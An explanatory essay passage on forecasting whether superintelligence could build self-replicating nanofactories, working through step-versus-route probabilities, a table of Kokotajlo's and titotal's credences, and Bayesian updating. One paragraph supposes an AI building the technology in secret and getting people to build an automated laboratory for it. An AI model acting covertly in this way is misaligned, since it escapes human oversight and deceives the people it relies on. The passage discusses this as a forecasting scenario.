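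His forecast of 60 years from 2023 runs to 2083, so nobody can score it for decades. It also assumes the pace of research in 2023, so it doesn't contradict someone who expects AI to do the work much faster. The missed dates don't contradict that view either, because they were forecasts about human researchers. But Drexler and Yudkowsky underestimated how long the work would take, and if they did so because they underestimated the number of obstacles, a superintelligence would face those obstacles too.

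### Steps and routes

A forecaster can also build an estimate from its parts. Suppose a nanofactory requires ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten work is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or 35 per cent. Now suppose instead that there are thirty possible routes to a nanofactory and each has only a 5 per cent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

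1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

or 79 per cent. Sceptics usually count steps and supporters usually count routes. titotal, for example, says that a single unworkable step would be enough to ruin the whole diamondoid process. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who replied to him, pointed to the many other materials a designer could use.

Neither calculation is reliable, because steps and routes are rarely independent. A designer good enough to solve one hard problem in molecular engineering will probably be good at the next. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a superintelligence is good enough to give each step a 98 per cent chance of working, and that otherwise each step has a 58 per cent chance. Any given step still has a 90 per cent chance overall. But because the steps tend to succeed together, the chance that all ten work is 65 per cent, instead of the 35 per cent it would be if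 they were independent.

Correlation between routes has the opposite effect. Perhaps all thirty need tools that can place atoms reliably in bulk, and there is only a 25 per cent chance that such tools are possible. If they are, each route has a 20 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works can't exceed 25 per cent, however many routes there are.

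The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the problem, and it can change a lot without any new evidence about chemistry. A sceptic who splits ten steps into twenty and still gives each one 90 per cent lowers the overall probability from 35 per cent to 12. A supporter who thinks of thirty more routes at 5 per cent each raises it from 79 per cent to 95.

Real engineering projects combine both structures, since most steps can be done in more than one way. If each of ten steps has three independent solutions, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, the project has a 26 per cent chance of success. With five such solutions per step, it has a 73 per cent chance. Success therefore depends heavily on how many ways there are to solve the hardest step.

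### Two people's numbers

Kokotajlo replied to titotal's essay the day it appeared. He accepted that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce atomically precise manufacturing in our lifetimes, though Drexler and the young Yudkowsky had expected it to, but he asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. Both then gave their credences, which they stressed were guesses.

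| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory possible? | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is a self-copying machine that outdoes life possible in any material? | 95%, for one far more capable and programmable than organisms | over 95%, for one more impressive than bacteria and viruses |
| If so, could a galactic empire of superintelligences build it in a million years? | "of course" | almost certain |
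| Could a million superintelligences build it within a few years? | about 50% | his guess is no |

The largest numerical gap is over diamondoid. Part of it is a real disagreement about chemistry, but the two were also estimating different things. Kokotajlo asked whether any arrangement of atoms would work, including designs nobody has thought of. titotal judged a particular process, in which huge numbers of diamondoid tools build more diamondoid and everything else. He pointed out that researchers had already found problems with this process, such as tools fusing when their tips touch. Kokotajlo himself gave only about a 5 per cent chance that the machine would actually be made of diamondoid, because something merely good enough would probably take far less research.

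The answers titotal and Kokotajlo gave about other materials look almost identical but concern different machines. A redesigned microbe that grew faster and survived more heat might fit titotal's description, and he said he had no idea how impressive the best possible replicator would be. Kokotajlo required a general-purpose factory. The difference matters because, as another commenter, Muireall, explained, a designer without the stiffness of diamondoid is likely to end up with something closer to biology, in which parts drift about, steps sometimes fail and other machinery has to handle repairs.

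Yudkowsky joined the discussion that November and said he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid". He now spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the older word made people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond lattices. The broader term covers more possible machines, which makes the claim more likely to be true but less informative. Problems with diamond tools also no longer count against it.

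titotal and Kokotajlo had different situations in mind when they considered whether a few years would be enough. titotal pictured an AI trying to build the technology in secret. It would have to rely on people working at human speed, or get them to build an automated laboratory, which he thought would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo pictured a million superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them openly. He thought they might have their laboratory in under a year, or in a couple of years, and he agreed that secrecy would make the task significantly harder.

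Kokotajlo's 50 per cent therefore applies only if his scenario happens. He thought a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030. titotal thought that claim was wild, and also doubted that the superintelligences would cooperate. Someone who accepted the 50 per cent but gave the scenario a 20 per cent chance would give a nanofactory built that way a 10 per cent chance.

Kokotajlo's method is more useful than his estimate. Nobody knows how much more research a nanofactory needs, so he spreads his probability over many factors of ten and asks how many of them the superintelligences could cover. Suppose, for example, that people have put 1,000 person-years into the problem so far, and that the total effort required is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten factors of ten. A million superintelligences thinking 100 times faster than people would put in 300 million person-years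 in three years. That is 300,000 times what people have done, or about five and a half factors of ten, so they would have a 55 per cent chance of succeeding.

But if experiments limit progress, the chance depends on how many the superintelligences can run. If they could run only 100 times as many as people have run so far, they would cover two factors of ten and have a 20 per cent chance. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. Kokotajlo thought insight would be easy to come by and couldn't decide whether data or computing power would run short. Both chances also depend heavily on the assumed range, and would halve if the required effort could fall anywhere within twenty factors of ten.

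Ben Snodin, who keeps a database of resources on risks from advanced nanotechnology, suggested in the same discussion that both sides could be partly right. Nanotechnology is such a hard problem that it might come late compared with other inventions in a world with superintelligence, but it could still come soon if research were moving fast enough.

### How far one result should move a credence

People with such different starting points can still agree on how to respond to new evidence. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

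new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

In an example with invented numbers, a sceptic thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a nanofactory is possible, which is odds of 1 to 19. Before an experiment on placing carbon atoms, she estimates that it has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if a nanofactory is possible and a 20 per cent chance if not. The experiment succeeds. Because success was 2.5 times as likely if a nanofactory is possible as if it is not, her odds rise to 2.5 to 19, or a probability of about 12 per cent.

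If the experiment had failed, her credence would have dropped to about 3 per cent. A success is evidence for the claim only if a failure would have been evidence against it.

A supporter who started at 80 per cent and accepted the same two judgments would rise to 91 per cent. Both people have moved towards the claim, but they are still far apart. The sceptic would need four independent successes of this strength to go above 50 per cent. Several papers from one company, using the same kind of microscope and similar tools, are not independent.

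She should also allow for mistakes. Suppose researchers wrongly report success in one of every ten failed experiments. The report would then raise her credence only to about 9 per cent, and an independent replication could bring it part of the way back up to what it would be without the risk of mistakes.

The result would also affect her credence in narrower claims. Suppose she had given 2 per cent to the claim that a nanofactory is possible and that a superintelligence could build one within a few years. If the experiment bears only on whether the machine is possible, this figure rises in the same proportion as her credence that the machine is possible, to a little under 5 per cent. She would still think that, if a nanofactory is possible, there is a 40 per cent chance that a superintelligence could build one that quickly. To change that estimate, she would need evidence about speed, such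 as how many rounds of experiments each new tool requires.
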